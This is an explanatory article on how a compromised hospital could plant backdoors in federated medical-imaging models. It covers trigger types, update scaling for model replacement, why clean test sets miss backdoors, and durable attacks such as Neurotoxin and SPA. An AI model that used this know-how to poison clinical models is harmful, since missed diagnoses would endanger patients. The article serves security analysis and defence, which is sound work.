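# Backdoors planted by a compromised hospital in federated medical-imaging models

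## Federated training and backdoors

Federated learning lets several institutions train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. In medical imaging, the institutions are usually hospitals, and the model is usually a neural network that takes a scan and returns a diagnosis or the outline of a tumour. Each hospital trains the model on its own images. It then sends the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to a coordinator, which combines the changes from all the hospitals into a shared model.

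Nobody outside a hospital can inspect the images and labels behind the update it sends to the shared model. An attacker who controls training at one hospital can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that makes the shared model misread any scan carrying a chosen mark while it reads all other scans normally.

### Why hospitals train together

Networks that read scans need large, varied collections of labelled images, but one hospital's archive tends to reflect its own scanners and local population. Pooling archives would solve this, but *Federated Learning* (Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak, 2025), a review of 154 research papers on medical imaging, notes that it requires ethical agreements, labelling, data management and anonymisation, which can extend beyond deleting names to masking the patient's face in the scan. Privacy law is a further obstacle. *Securing Federated Learning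 in Medical Image Analysis* (Abid, Benkaddour and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's GDPR and the American HIPAA among the rules that apply, and describes federation as most useful where strict regulation prevents institutions from sharing sensitive records.

Ciupek and colleagues cite studies in which federated models were competitive with models trained on pooled data, and others in which federated models outperformed those trained at a single institution. Consortia such as FeTS (brain tumours) and EXAM (COVID-19) have trained federated models.

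### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google designed federated training for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The method has also been adapted for hospitals.

The coordinator sends every hospital all the parameters of the current model. Each hospital runs its own images through the model in small batches, compares the outputs with the labels on file, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. A hospital with 5,000 images and batches of 50 makes 100 adjustments in one pass over its data. The hospital then subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended with and sends back the difference, called its update. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the old model, and starts the next round with the result. Training ends after a set number of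 rounds, or when the model is accurate enough at all the sites.

The averaging step is a single line:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n_k/n)·Δ_k

Here w(t) and w(t+1) are the lists of parameters before and after round t. Hospital k has n_k training images, and n is the total across all hospitals. Δ_k is hospital k's update, and Σ means a sum over all the hospitals taking part. The fraction n_k/n is hospital k's weight, so a hospital with a tenth of the images has a tenth of the influence on the average.

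McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging and write it as a weighted average of the hospitals' whole models. The two forms are equivalent because hospital k's model after local training is w(t) + Δ_k and the weights add up to 1, so averaging the models gives w(t) plus the weighted average of the updates. The form with updates is more convenient for studying an attack because it isolates each hospital's contribution.

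McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks produces a usable network. They used pairs of small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this second result, since every round starts from one shared model. It is still the standard choice in medicine. Ciupek and colleagues found it in common use across every type of scan and every task they reviewed.

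The formula includes no check on the updates it sums, so a Δ_k from doctored images gets the same weight as one from unaltered images.

### How hospitals differ from phones

Much of the theory of federated learning, and much of the research on attacking it, assumes that the participants are phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, from which the coordinator selects 50 to 5,000 for each round. Each phone will probably take part only once in training a model. The coordinator cannot address a specific phone, and 5% or more of the selected phones drop out of a round.

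Avent and colleagues describe a federation of organisations, which the literature calls "cross-silo", as having 2 to 100 members, each with an identity that the coordinator knows, and nearly all of them available all the time. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also put the maximum at about a hundred, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives two to a hundred and adds that each member should take part in the entire training. Imaging federations are mostly at the small end of this range. Most of the experiments that Ciupek and colleagues tabulate have ten participants or fewer.

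When fewer participants train a federated model, each has more influence on it. If all participants hold equal amounts of data, one hospital among 20 has a weight of 5% in a round, 250 times the 0.02% weight of one phone among 5,000. A compromised hospital can also influence the model in every round until training ends, while a compromised phone can do so in only one.

The small number of participants also helps the defence. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argued in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that when a model is trained on phones with millions of participants, nobody can ensure that all of them are honest. A consortium of 20 hospitals, all under contract, can at least ask a hospital to explain its update, provided it can tell which hospital sent it. Secure aggregation prevents this because it encrypts the individual updates and reveals only their sum.

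The third difference is that members have different patients, scanners and labelling habits. One may be a trauma centre, another a children's hospital, and a third a clinic for chronic lung disease. This variation, known as heterogeneity, makes honest updates point in different directions, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) argues that heterogeneity also makes poisoning more dangerous, because an attacker can exploit the skew in local updates to manipulate the shared model.

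### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

An attacker inside a hospital can interfere at two points, the first of which is the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples. For a hospital, this means altering images, labels or both. Even if the training software runs exactly as the consortium prescribed, it will turn bad data into a bad update.

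In model poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the update itself, directly changing the parameters in ways that training on the local data would not have. This requires control of the hospital's training software but gives the attacker more freedom. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced the term, stressed that such an attacker controls the entire training process, but only at one or a few participants.

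Both routes can lead to a backdoor. The mark or feature that activates it is called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues that added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and assigned the class to any image with the patch on it.

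A trigger can also be something already in the scene. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels all purple cars as birds. In a chest X-ray, the trigger could be a certain model of pacemaker, for example. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the test data. This is true of an added patch, because somebody must put it on the patient's scan. But a pacemaker trigger would activate the backdoor for every patient with that device, at every hospital using the model, without anyone altering a scan.

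Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test images containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. Both are high when a backdoor is successful.

When the attacker's chosen output is "healthy", only triggered scans of sick patients count toward the attack success rate, because a healthy patient's scan should get that output with or without a trigger. Even without a backdoor, this rate is above zero because detectors miss some sick patients. If a detector misses 10% of sick patients on ordinary scans, an attack success rate of 10% is not evidence of a backdoor.

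### Sabotage and evasion

Two other attacks can look similar from a distance, and they call for different defences.

General sabotage, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, also happens during training, but it degrades the model on all inputs. In a federation, the attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the participants. The sabotage is also comparatively easy to notice because, according to the same taxonomy, it usually does enough damage to standard performance metrics to show up in them. A consortium that tested its model before release would see the poor results and hold it back.

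In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters one image at the time of diagnosis, often too slightly for a person to see, until the model's output changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that evasion exploits the existing boundaries between a classifier's classes, whereas a backdoor attack moves those boundaries during training. Clean training data and honest updates therefore give no protection against evasion.

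Bagdasaryan and colleagues rated patch backdoors as strictly weaker than evasion, because an attacker who has to alter the scan at diagnosis anyway could fool the model without corrupting its training first. The objection is fair, but only partly convincing for hospitals. Evasion generally requires some access to the model, either to its inner workings or at least to its answers, to find an alteration that works. A patch backdoor needs the same simple mark each time, and a person with no access to the model could apply it. The objection does not apply to naturally occurring triggers, because nobody has to alter the scan.

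### A federation of 20 hospitals

In a hypothetical federation, twenty hospitals, each with 5,000 chest X-rays, train one detector for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Each hospital holds 5% of the 100,000 images and so has a weight of 5%, which means the averaging formula adds one twentieth of each update to the old model.

An attacker controls hospital H, which has 5,000 X-rays. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to 250 that show a collapsed lung and falsely labels them "no pneumothorax". The other 4,750 are unaltered and correctly labelled. The poisoned images make up 5% of H's data and 0.25% of the federation's. H trains locally in batches of 50, so a batch contains two or three poisoned images on average. The unaltered images train the detector to read ordinary X-rays correctly, while the poisoned ones push it towards also treating the mark as a sign of no pneumothorax.

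Suppose the attack works and the shared model learns both rules. The consortium then tests the detector on 10,000 fresh X-rays, of which 1,000 show a pneumothorax. None carries the mark, because the consortium doesn't know it exists. If a detector from an honest federation would find 900 of the 1,000, the backdoored one finds the same 900, provided it treats unmarked images the same way. Both have a sensitivity of 90%, the same false alarms, and the same value for any other figure the consortium could compute from their answers. A test set ten times the size would narrow the margin of error but still not reveal the backdoor. If the mark were added to those 1,000 X-rays, the first detector would still find about 900, while the backdoored one might find 50 and miss the other 950, an attack success rate of 95%.

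A few triggered images in the test set would do little to reveal a backdoor. If 10 of the 1,000 pneumothorax cases contained the trigger and the detector missed all 10, it would lose about nine cases it would otherwise have found, and sensitivity would drop from 90% to 89.1%. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point, so the drop would look like chance variation.

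Planting a real backdoor may slightly reduce accuracy on clean images. But the consortium has no version of its model trained without the attacker for comparison, so it can't tell whether a sensitivity of 89% is lower than it would otherwise have been. Testing at the member hospitals instead of on a central set would also miss the backdoor. Ciupek and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which every site measures the shared model on its own test images and the consortium averages the scores. In this federation, 19 of the 20 sites have no images with the mark, and the attacker controls what the twentieth reports.

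## How an attacker could use one hospital

An attacker can corrupt the update a hospital sends to the coordinator without running the hospital. An employee who can edit labels has some influence over the update, and an intruder on the computer that trains the model has almost complete control of it. The table compares four footholds at hospital H, ordered by how much control each gives over training.

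| Foothold | Labels | Training images | The update itself | New scans before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member who can edit labels | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anyone who can write to the image archive | Only if the archive holds them | Yes | No | Yes, at H |
| Intruder on the training computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hospital itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at H |

An attacker with write access to the archive has less control over training than one who controls the training computer, but can also alter new scans before anyone reads them, which many triggers depend on.

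### What each foothold allows

Staff who can edit only labels need a trigger that already appears in some of the hospital's X-rays, such as a pacemaker, because they cannot draw a mark on the images. Suppose a tenth of the X-rays in the example federation show a collapsed lung, and 4% of those patients have a pacemaker. Of Hospital H's 5,000 X-rays, 500 would then show a collapsed lung, and only 20 of those would also show a pacemaker, far fewer than the 250 images the attacker marked in the original example.

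The image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system), stores images from the scanners and sends them to radiologists' screens. Someone who can write to it can mark as many images as they like. Changes to old scans may go unnoticed because staff have little reason to reopen a scan after a radiologist has reported on it. The attacker may be unable to change the labels if the consortium keeps them in a separate file, but that would not necessarily stop the attack. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes backdoors that rely on changes to the images and leave the labels plausible.

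An intruder on the training computer can alter its copies of the images and leave the archive untouched, so an audit of the archive would find nothing wrong. The intruder can also edit the update directly. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), an attacker in this position chooses the training examples, the labels and the goal of the training, but has to return an update of the right shape and cannot touch the other participants' data or the coordinator's test set.

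The intruder may also be able to overstate how much data H has. If H claims 20,000 X-rays instead of 5,000, the federation's apparent total rises to 115,000 and H's weight rises from 5% to 17.4%. A coordinator can prevent this by fixing the weights in advance or checking the counts.

A malicious hospital has the same technical powers as an outsider who has broken into one, but fewer people to hide from. An outsider has to get past H's security staff and may lose access at any time. If the hospital's management is behind the attack, the attackers receive the consortium's questions about a strange update.

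### Evidence that outsiders can reach the scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how easily an outsider could get at a hospital's scans. With the hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS. The installation took 30 seconds. They could then reach the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

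The PACS software supplier had over 2,000 installations worldwide. It told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. An internet search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed online. A report cited by Mirsky and colleagues attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders. These figures all date from 2019 or earlier, so they do not show how exposed hospitals are today.

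To show what an intruder could do with the scans, the researchers also trained one neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. Three radiologists then read 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. For the first 80 scans, they did not know that any had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with erased tumours to be healthy. After a warning, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals in the last 20 scans, according to the paper's introduction. Its results section gives 70% and 90%.

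The researchers altered scans to mislead whoever read them but did not train a diagnostic model on the results, so this was not poisoning. The 70 scans came from a public research collection, not from patients awaiting a diagnosis. Some retellings blur this, including an article by IMT, a French group of engineering schools, which describes hackers who used malware to access almost 70 lung scans and caused medical staff to diagnose cancers incorrectly. The study is good evidence that an intruder could have reached one hospital's scans, and that altered scans can be convincing.

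Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners sign each image digitally, so that software can detect any later change. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, supports signatures, but the researchers had not seen a PACS that used them. In a federation, signatures would expose marks added to images in the archive, provided the training software checked the signatures. Signatures would not help against false labels or an altered model update.

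### A threat analysis of hospital AI

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, a preprint posted in November 2025, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues consider who might carry out such an attack and how. They selected 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and applied the findings to eight invented healthcare scenarios, but ran no attacks themselves. A journal version, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, followed in January 2026.

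Their main concern is insiders who contribute data as part of their ordinary work, such as radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators. These insiders can add or alter training examples but can't access the model's code or the computers that train it.

The federated scenario gives the attacker more power. Between 20 and 50 institutions train a shared model to classify pathology images, and an attacker who controls one of them sends poisoned updates. The model then misclassifies rare cancers at every institution, even though the coordinator uses robust aggregation, which limits the effect of outlying updates. An ordinary insider could attempt a version of this by altering H's data, but could not edit the update. Abtahi and colleagues also describe attackers coordinating small injections across several institutions, a larger operation than compromising one site.

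The journal version rates confidence in this scenario as "medium", which means that studies in related fields support it. The support is two general studies of attacks on federated learning and the growing use of federated learning in healthcare, so the scenario is argued by analogy. The preprint called it "nearly impossible" to identify the compromised institution, while the journal version more cautiously calls it very difficult.

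The scenarios in both versions are hypothetical; the preprint describes them as "not reports of documented incidents", and the journal version calls them projections. The closest real precedent that Abtahi and colleagues offer is SolarWinds, in which attackers compromised a software company's product and reached thousands of its customers. That attack involved neither a hospital's training data nor a medical model. They nevertheless conclude that clinical AI will suffer data poisoning and that only the timing is uncertain. Their analysis shows how it could happen but gives no basis for estimating how likely it is. Their figure of 100 to 500 poisoned images for a successful attack also needs separate examination in a federation, where the coordinator averages one hospital's update with many others.

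### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger has to survive the processing a scan goes through before it reaches the network. Resizing can do the most damage. A chest X-ray can measure 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, and many networks take much smaller images. Shrinking it to 256 by 256 reduces a mark of 4 by 4 pixels to about a sixth of one pixel. To cover 4 by 4 pixels after shrinking, the mark would have to cover about 31 by 47 pixels in the original. An intruder on the training computer may have access to images that the software has already shrunk, but at diagnosis the attacker would usually have to add the mark to the full-sized scan.

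A **visible patch** can work even when it is very small, if it reaches the network intact. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports backdoors in chest X-ray models that responded to black squares from 1 by 1 to 4 by 4 pixels, though larger squares worked better. In that study, 40% of the training images contained a square, whereas hospital H holds only 5% of the federation's images.

Their networks learned the trigger even when the square's position varied from image to image. If the position never varies in training, moving the square later can defeat the attack. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that fixed triggers became far less effective when their location or appearance at test time differed from training. Contrast adjustment is less of an obstacle because a black square generally stays black when software stretches the range of greys.

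Whether a radiologist would notice a patch depends on what they are looking for. Mirsky and colleagues crudely pasted tumours into ten scans and asked one radiologist to pick out the fakes from a set of 20. The radiologist caught all ten but wrongly flagged three authentic scans as fake. In the main experiment, when the radiologists did not know about the tampering, only one remarked on anything abnormal, some noise where a tumour had been. X-rays also carry legitimate lettering, such as left and right markers, so a small mark near the edge could pass for part of it.

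The attacker can blend a faint pattern into the whole scan instead of covering a few pixels. Each new pixel value is (1 − α) times the original value plus α times the pattern's value, and a small α makes the pattern hard to see. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that networks could still learn a small patch as a trigger when it slightly changed the existing pixel values instead of replacing them.

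Fine patterns tend to average out when software shrinks the image, while broad ones survive. Adjusting the contrast can make both fine and broad patterns easier for a radiologist to see. Many X-rays have 4,096 grey levels. If a radiologist spreads 400 of them across the screen's full brightness range, a difference of 40 levels grows from about 1% of that range to 10%. *StealthMark* (2026) states that backdoor triggers have become imperceptible to humans, but this is too broad a claim for radiology, because radiologists routinely change the contrast to bring out faint detail.

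**A change in image frequencies.** A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2022) mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of a chosen trigger image into those of the scan but keeps the scan's phases, so edges and organs stay where they were. The attack planted backdoors in models that classify skin lesions, outline kidney tumours and detect artefacts in endoscopy images. An earlier version of the paper (2021) names federated learning as one setting where such attacks could happen in practice.

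This kind of trigger should survive resizing well, because shrinking an image mainly removes fine detail and the trigger is in the broad waves. A uniform contrast change would strengthen or weaken the trigger and the anatomy by the same factor. Corrections that vary across the image could disrupt the trigger. A radiologist would see no distinct mark, though a strong trigger could alter the shading of the whole image.

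**A change in raw scanner measurements.** A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from the measurements. Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into these measurements (*Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, MICCAI 2024). A carelessly chosen pattern would leave noise and artefacts in the image, so they computed one that had a large effect on the diagnosis but a small effect on the reconstruction.

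The researchers tested the attack on lung scans from 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without. It succeeded on 98.4% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. These figures may be too high because the researchers split the data by image, so similar slices from the same patient could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

Yang and colleagues measured image damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better. The computed trigger scored 42 decibels, a typical error of 0.8% of the brightness range. An ordinary patch in the raw measurements scored 16 decibels, an error of about 16%. The small error suggests the computed trigger would be hard to see, but they report no test with radiologists.

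The trigger survives reconstruction. The network in the experiment read images of 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers report no test of contrast adjustment, but they found that cutting the trigger's strength to a third reduced the attack's success rate from 97.9% to 2.7%, so processing that weakens the trigger might disable it.

This attack also needs deeper access than Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated in their hospital break-in. Their device intercepted finished images on the way to the PACS. To change the raw measurements, an attacker would have to reach the scanner or intercept the data before reconstruction.

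The trigger could be **a natural feature** of the scan, such as a pacemaker. A pacemaker is large enough to survive resizing, stays bright when the contrast changes, and gives radiologists no reason to be suspicious. Most of the evidence for natural triggers comes from outside medicine, though. Herath and colleagues attacked federated models using sunglasses in photographs of faces and a small blue symbol above stop signs. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that objects worn on the face remained effective triggers after image compression and added noise, although earrings worked much less well than the other six objects. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) also claims that objects blended into the scene by an image generator are robust to visual distortion.

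*ConSeg* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that outline objects, notes that natural triggers often have low attack success rates because their signal is weaker. An attacker can design a patch that the network learns easily, but can't redesign a natural trigger such as a pacemaker.

The honest hospitals' images also work against a natural trigger. In the example, the other 19 hospitals have about 380 correctly labelled X-rays of collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, which teach the model the opposite of what H's 20 relabelled images teach it. An invented mark avoids this problem because no other hospital has images that carry it.

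The consortium's test set would also contain the natural trigger, since about 40 of its 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs would show a pacemaker. A backdoored detector with a 95% attack success rate would find 2 of those 40 collapsed lungs, while one without the backdoor would find 36. Overall sensitivity would drop from 90% to 86.6%, which the consortium could easily blame on something else. Measuring sensitivity separately for patients with pacemakers would expose the problem.

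### Getting the trigger onto a patient's scan

A backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears in a scan that the model analyzes. Studies of medical backdoors often assume that it will. *BAPLe++* (2026), a study of medical foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), assumes that the attacker can add the trigger to images when the model is in use, and cites FIBA as a precedent. Yang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker has to break into the scanner again at diagnosis.

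Assuming that the attacker can mark scans is a much bigger assumption in a federation than in a single hospital. The coordinator distributes the backdoored model to all 20 hospitals, but an attacker who can write to H's archive can mark only H's scans. To make the detector miss a collapsed lung elsewhere, they would have to break into that hospital too or get the mark onto the scan by another route. For example, patients sometimes bring earlier scans on a disc, and a small metal object on the skin shows up on an X-ray. But the attacker would have to arrange for somebody to handle the disc or wear the object for every patient.

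An attacker who can alter scans at diagnosis could erase the disease from the image instead of adding a trigger. This is more powerful because it can also deceive radiologists, as erasing the tumour did in the CT experiment. A trigger leaves the disease visible, so a radiologist can still find a collapsed lung that the detector misses. Triggers are therefore most dangerous where staff act on the model's output before anyone looks at the image, such as when that output determines which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

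With a natural trigger, such as a pacemaker, the attacker needs no access at diagnosis. Suppose each of the 20 hospitals X-rays 500 people with a collapsed lung every year, and 4% of them have a pacemaker. That is 400 patients a year across the federation. A detector without the backdoor, at 90% sensitivity, would miss 40 of them, while the backdoored one, at a 95% attack success rate, would miss 380. The attacker could not choose which pacemaker patients the detector missed, and some would be H's own.

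### Motives

Abtahi and colleagues list possible goals that include harming particular groups of patients, sabotaging an institution, undermining a rival, acting on an ideology, and personal gain. Mirsky and colleagues give more specific goals for tampering with scans, including murder, insurance fraud, extortion, and faking a cancer to force a political candidate to step down. A backdoor is poorly suited to some of these goals because its trigger must be present at diagnosis.

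A backdoor is a roundabout way to harm one chosen person. The attacker would usually need to alter that person's scan to insert the trigger, and could then add or remove signs of disease directly. Natural features are of little use as triggers for this purpose because few are unique to one patient.

Insurance fraud is more plausible, since a claimant would willingly supply the trigger. The backdoor would make the model report an injury or disease that the claimant does not have. But a claimant who can alter their own scan could fake the evidence directly, so a backdoor would make sense only if the scheme involved many claimants or if software assessed the scans with little human checking.

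A hospital that wanted to damage its rivals would have to use the backdoored model itself or find an excuse not to. With a natural trigger, its own patients would be at risk unless its staff knew when to ignore the model. An attacker who wanted to discredit the consortium or extort money from it would need much less access, because one marked X-ray that the model misread would be enough to show that the backdoor existed. The preprint by Abtahi and colleagues lists opposition to AI in healthcare as a possible motive, and an attacker with that motive might want the backdoor to be discovered.

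A natural trigger is best suited to harming a group of patients. In one scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider with access to the PACS makes a pneumonia detector miss the disease in patients from certain demographic groups. They cite research showing that imaging models can recognise a patient's race, so the trigger would not need to be a visible object. A larger group would give H more images to relabel, but the other hospitals would also have more correctly labelled ones, still 19 for every one of H's if their patients were similar. If the attack succeeded anyway, the failures would resemble the disparities doctors already know from other medical software, and the consortium might blame unrepresentative training data.

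## How one hospital changes the shared model

Hospital H's update has a weight of one twentieth, so the shared model receives only 5% of the change H's training makes in a round. This dilution can defeat an attacker who takes part only once. But H takes part in every round, and the honest hospitals' training does not necessarily undo what H adds.

### Why honest training may leave a backdoor in place

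Suppose the shared detector has started to treat H's mark as a sign of no pneumothorax. None of the 95,000 X-rays at the other 19 hospitals carries the mark, so the backdoor causes no errors there for training to correct.

Training at the honest hospitals can still weaken the backdoor by accident. The parameters that respond to the mark also help the detector read ordinary X-rays, so adjusting them for those images can disturb that response. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability that its new training data no longer exercise.

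How quickly a backdoor fades depends partly on its trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to label cars as birds when the car was painted green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. The striped wall worked better than the green paint. The researchers suspected that green cars looked more like the honest participants' images, so honest updates were more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

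How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when the attacker plants it. In a word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, participants are learning the same common patterns, and their updates add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later updates reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and mostly cancel out.

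### A toy model of dilution

A simple model illustrates how H's influence and the honest hospitals' forgetting interact. Its numbers do not come from an experiment.

Let b be the strength of the backdoor, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong as H's training tries to make it). In each round, H's training alone would raise b to 1, but averaging passes on only a twentieth of that increase. Each honest hospital's training erases a share e of the existing strength, and the 19 honest hospitals have a combined weight of 19/20:

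b(t+1) = b(t) + (1/20)·(1 − b(t)) − (19/20)·e·b(t)

The strength b stops changing when H adds as much as the others erase, which happens at b = 1/(1 + 19e). If H leaves, or stays and trains honestly, every hospital still training erases the share e, so b is multiplied by 1 − e each round. In the table, b starts at 0 and H leaves after round 50.

| Share erased per round (e) | b after 10 rounds | b after 50 rounds | 10 rounds after H leaves | 50 rounds after H leaves |
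|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With no forgetting, dilution only delays the backdoor. With e = 0.05, b levels off near 0.51, then halves about every 14 rounds once H leaves. With e = 0.2, b never gets far above 0.2 and halves about every three rounds after H leaves. This decay requires further training, so if H attacks until the last round, the consortium releases the model with the backdoor at full strength, and it does not fade afterwards.

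A detector gives each X-ray a score and reports a pneumothorax if the score is above a threshold. The backdoor lowers the scores of marked X-rays, but the detector misses a patient only if the score falls below the threshold. A half-strength backdoor could therefore hide nearly every marked pneumothorax or almost none, depending on how far above the threshold the scores were originally, so the strength b is not an attack success rate.

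A real network also has no constant e. In the photo experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate dropped after the attack and then rose again without any further attack, which the toy model cannot reproduce.

### Replacing the model in one round

An intruder on H's training computer can cancel the dilution by enlarging the update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Suppose the intruder has trained a backdoored model with parameters X and wants it to become the next shared model. With 20 equal weights, the averaging formula has to give

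X = w(t) + (1/20)·Δ_H + (1/20)·Σ Δ_k

where the sum covers the 19 honest hospitals. Solving for H's update gives

Δ_H = 20·(X − w(t)) − Σ Δ_k

The intruder cannot see the honest updates. Late in training, however, they roughly cancel out, so the intruder can ignore their sum:

Δ_H ≈ 20·(X − w(t))

The scaling factor is 1 divided by H's weight. If H raised its weight to 17.4% by claiming 20,000 X-rays, as in the earlier example, a factor of 5.75 would be enough.

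Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 participants, ten of them chosen at random in each round. One attacker taking part in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually, while accuracy on ordinary photos was unaffected. Poisoning the attacker's data without scaling the update did not plant the backdoor in one round.

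When attackers took part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of participants compromised worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. The gap was larger for word prediction, where model replacement needed 8 compromised participants out of about 80,000 to reach a 50% success rate. Data poisoning needed 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

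The weakness of model replacement is the size of the update. If X is as far from the current model as an honest hospital's model would be, H's update is 20 times as long as an honest one, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. A coordinator who can see individual updates would easily notice this, and a limit on their length would undo the scaling. The intruder could scale the update by a smaller factor and replace the model only partly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still found high success rates with factors below 100, which was the factor full replacement required in their experiments.

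Data poisoning is slower than full replacement but less conspicuous. H's software trains as prescribed on the doctored data and sends an update of roughly ordinary length every round. In the toy model with e = 0, poisoning takes 45 rounds to bring b to 0.9, while full replacement would push b above 0.9 in one round.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic because the attacker needs more control. This is a fair point for hospitals, where an employee who can edit only images or labels cannot scale an update. The paper also argues that a lone attacker who relies on data poisoning must poison more data, which makes the attack easier to detect, and that the backdoor may fade through forgetting.

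Fading is a weaker safeguard in a hospital federation than in most experiments. If the coordinator picks ten of 100 participants at random each round, a single attacker takes part in about one round in ten, with a weight of 10%. Its average weight is 1% per round, compared with H's 5% in every round. With e = 0.05, the toy model gives this attacker a long-run average b of about 0.17, compared with 0.51 for H.

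### Backdoors designed to last

Much of the research on federated backdoors is about making them last after the attacker stops. Such a backdoor could remain in the shared model after the consortium expels H partway through training, or through years of further updates after H removes the intruder.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) directed the attack at parameters that change little during training, so that honest updates would be less likely to overwrite it. Across ten language and vision tasks, it found that this could double the durability of the best existing backdoors. In the toy model, doubling durability roughly means halving e. Reducing e from 0.05 to 0.025 would lengthen the backdoor's half-life from about 14 rounds to 27, and b would reach 0.68 instead of 0.51 while H is still attacking.

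Chameleon, another attack designed for durability, exploits relationships between training images. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it and Neurotoxin with ordinary data poisoning and with their own attack, SPA. SPA trains the network to represent triggered images internally much as it does genuine images of the target class. It also repeatedly adjusts the trigger to suit the current shared model.

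The comparison used 100 participants, with ten chosen at random each round. One attacker could join only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and took part about ten times. The table gives attack success rates under the basic averaging rule on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and German traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data poisoning | 67.03% | 71.31% | 98.73% |
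| Neurotoxin | 63.79% | 74.74% | 98.62% |
| Chameleon | 48.78% | 33.09% | 96.33% |
| SPA | 99.91% | 99.97% | 99.57% |

On traffic signs, ten appearances were enough for every method, including ordinary poisoning. Training and the attack both ended at round 2,100, so these figures measure how well each attack planted a backdoor, not how long the backdoor lasted.

To test durability, Zhu and colleagues extended training to round 3,000 and gave the attacker three participants instead of one. SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for the last 900 rounds, while backdoors planted with Neurotoxin, Chameleon and ordinary poisoning faded quickly. In another test, a single attacker took part in ten consecutive rounds at either the start or the end of the attack period. They report that the backdoor persisted to round 3,000 in both cases.

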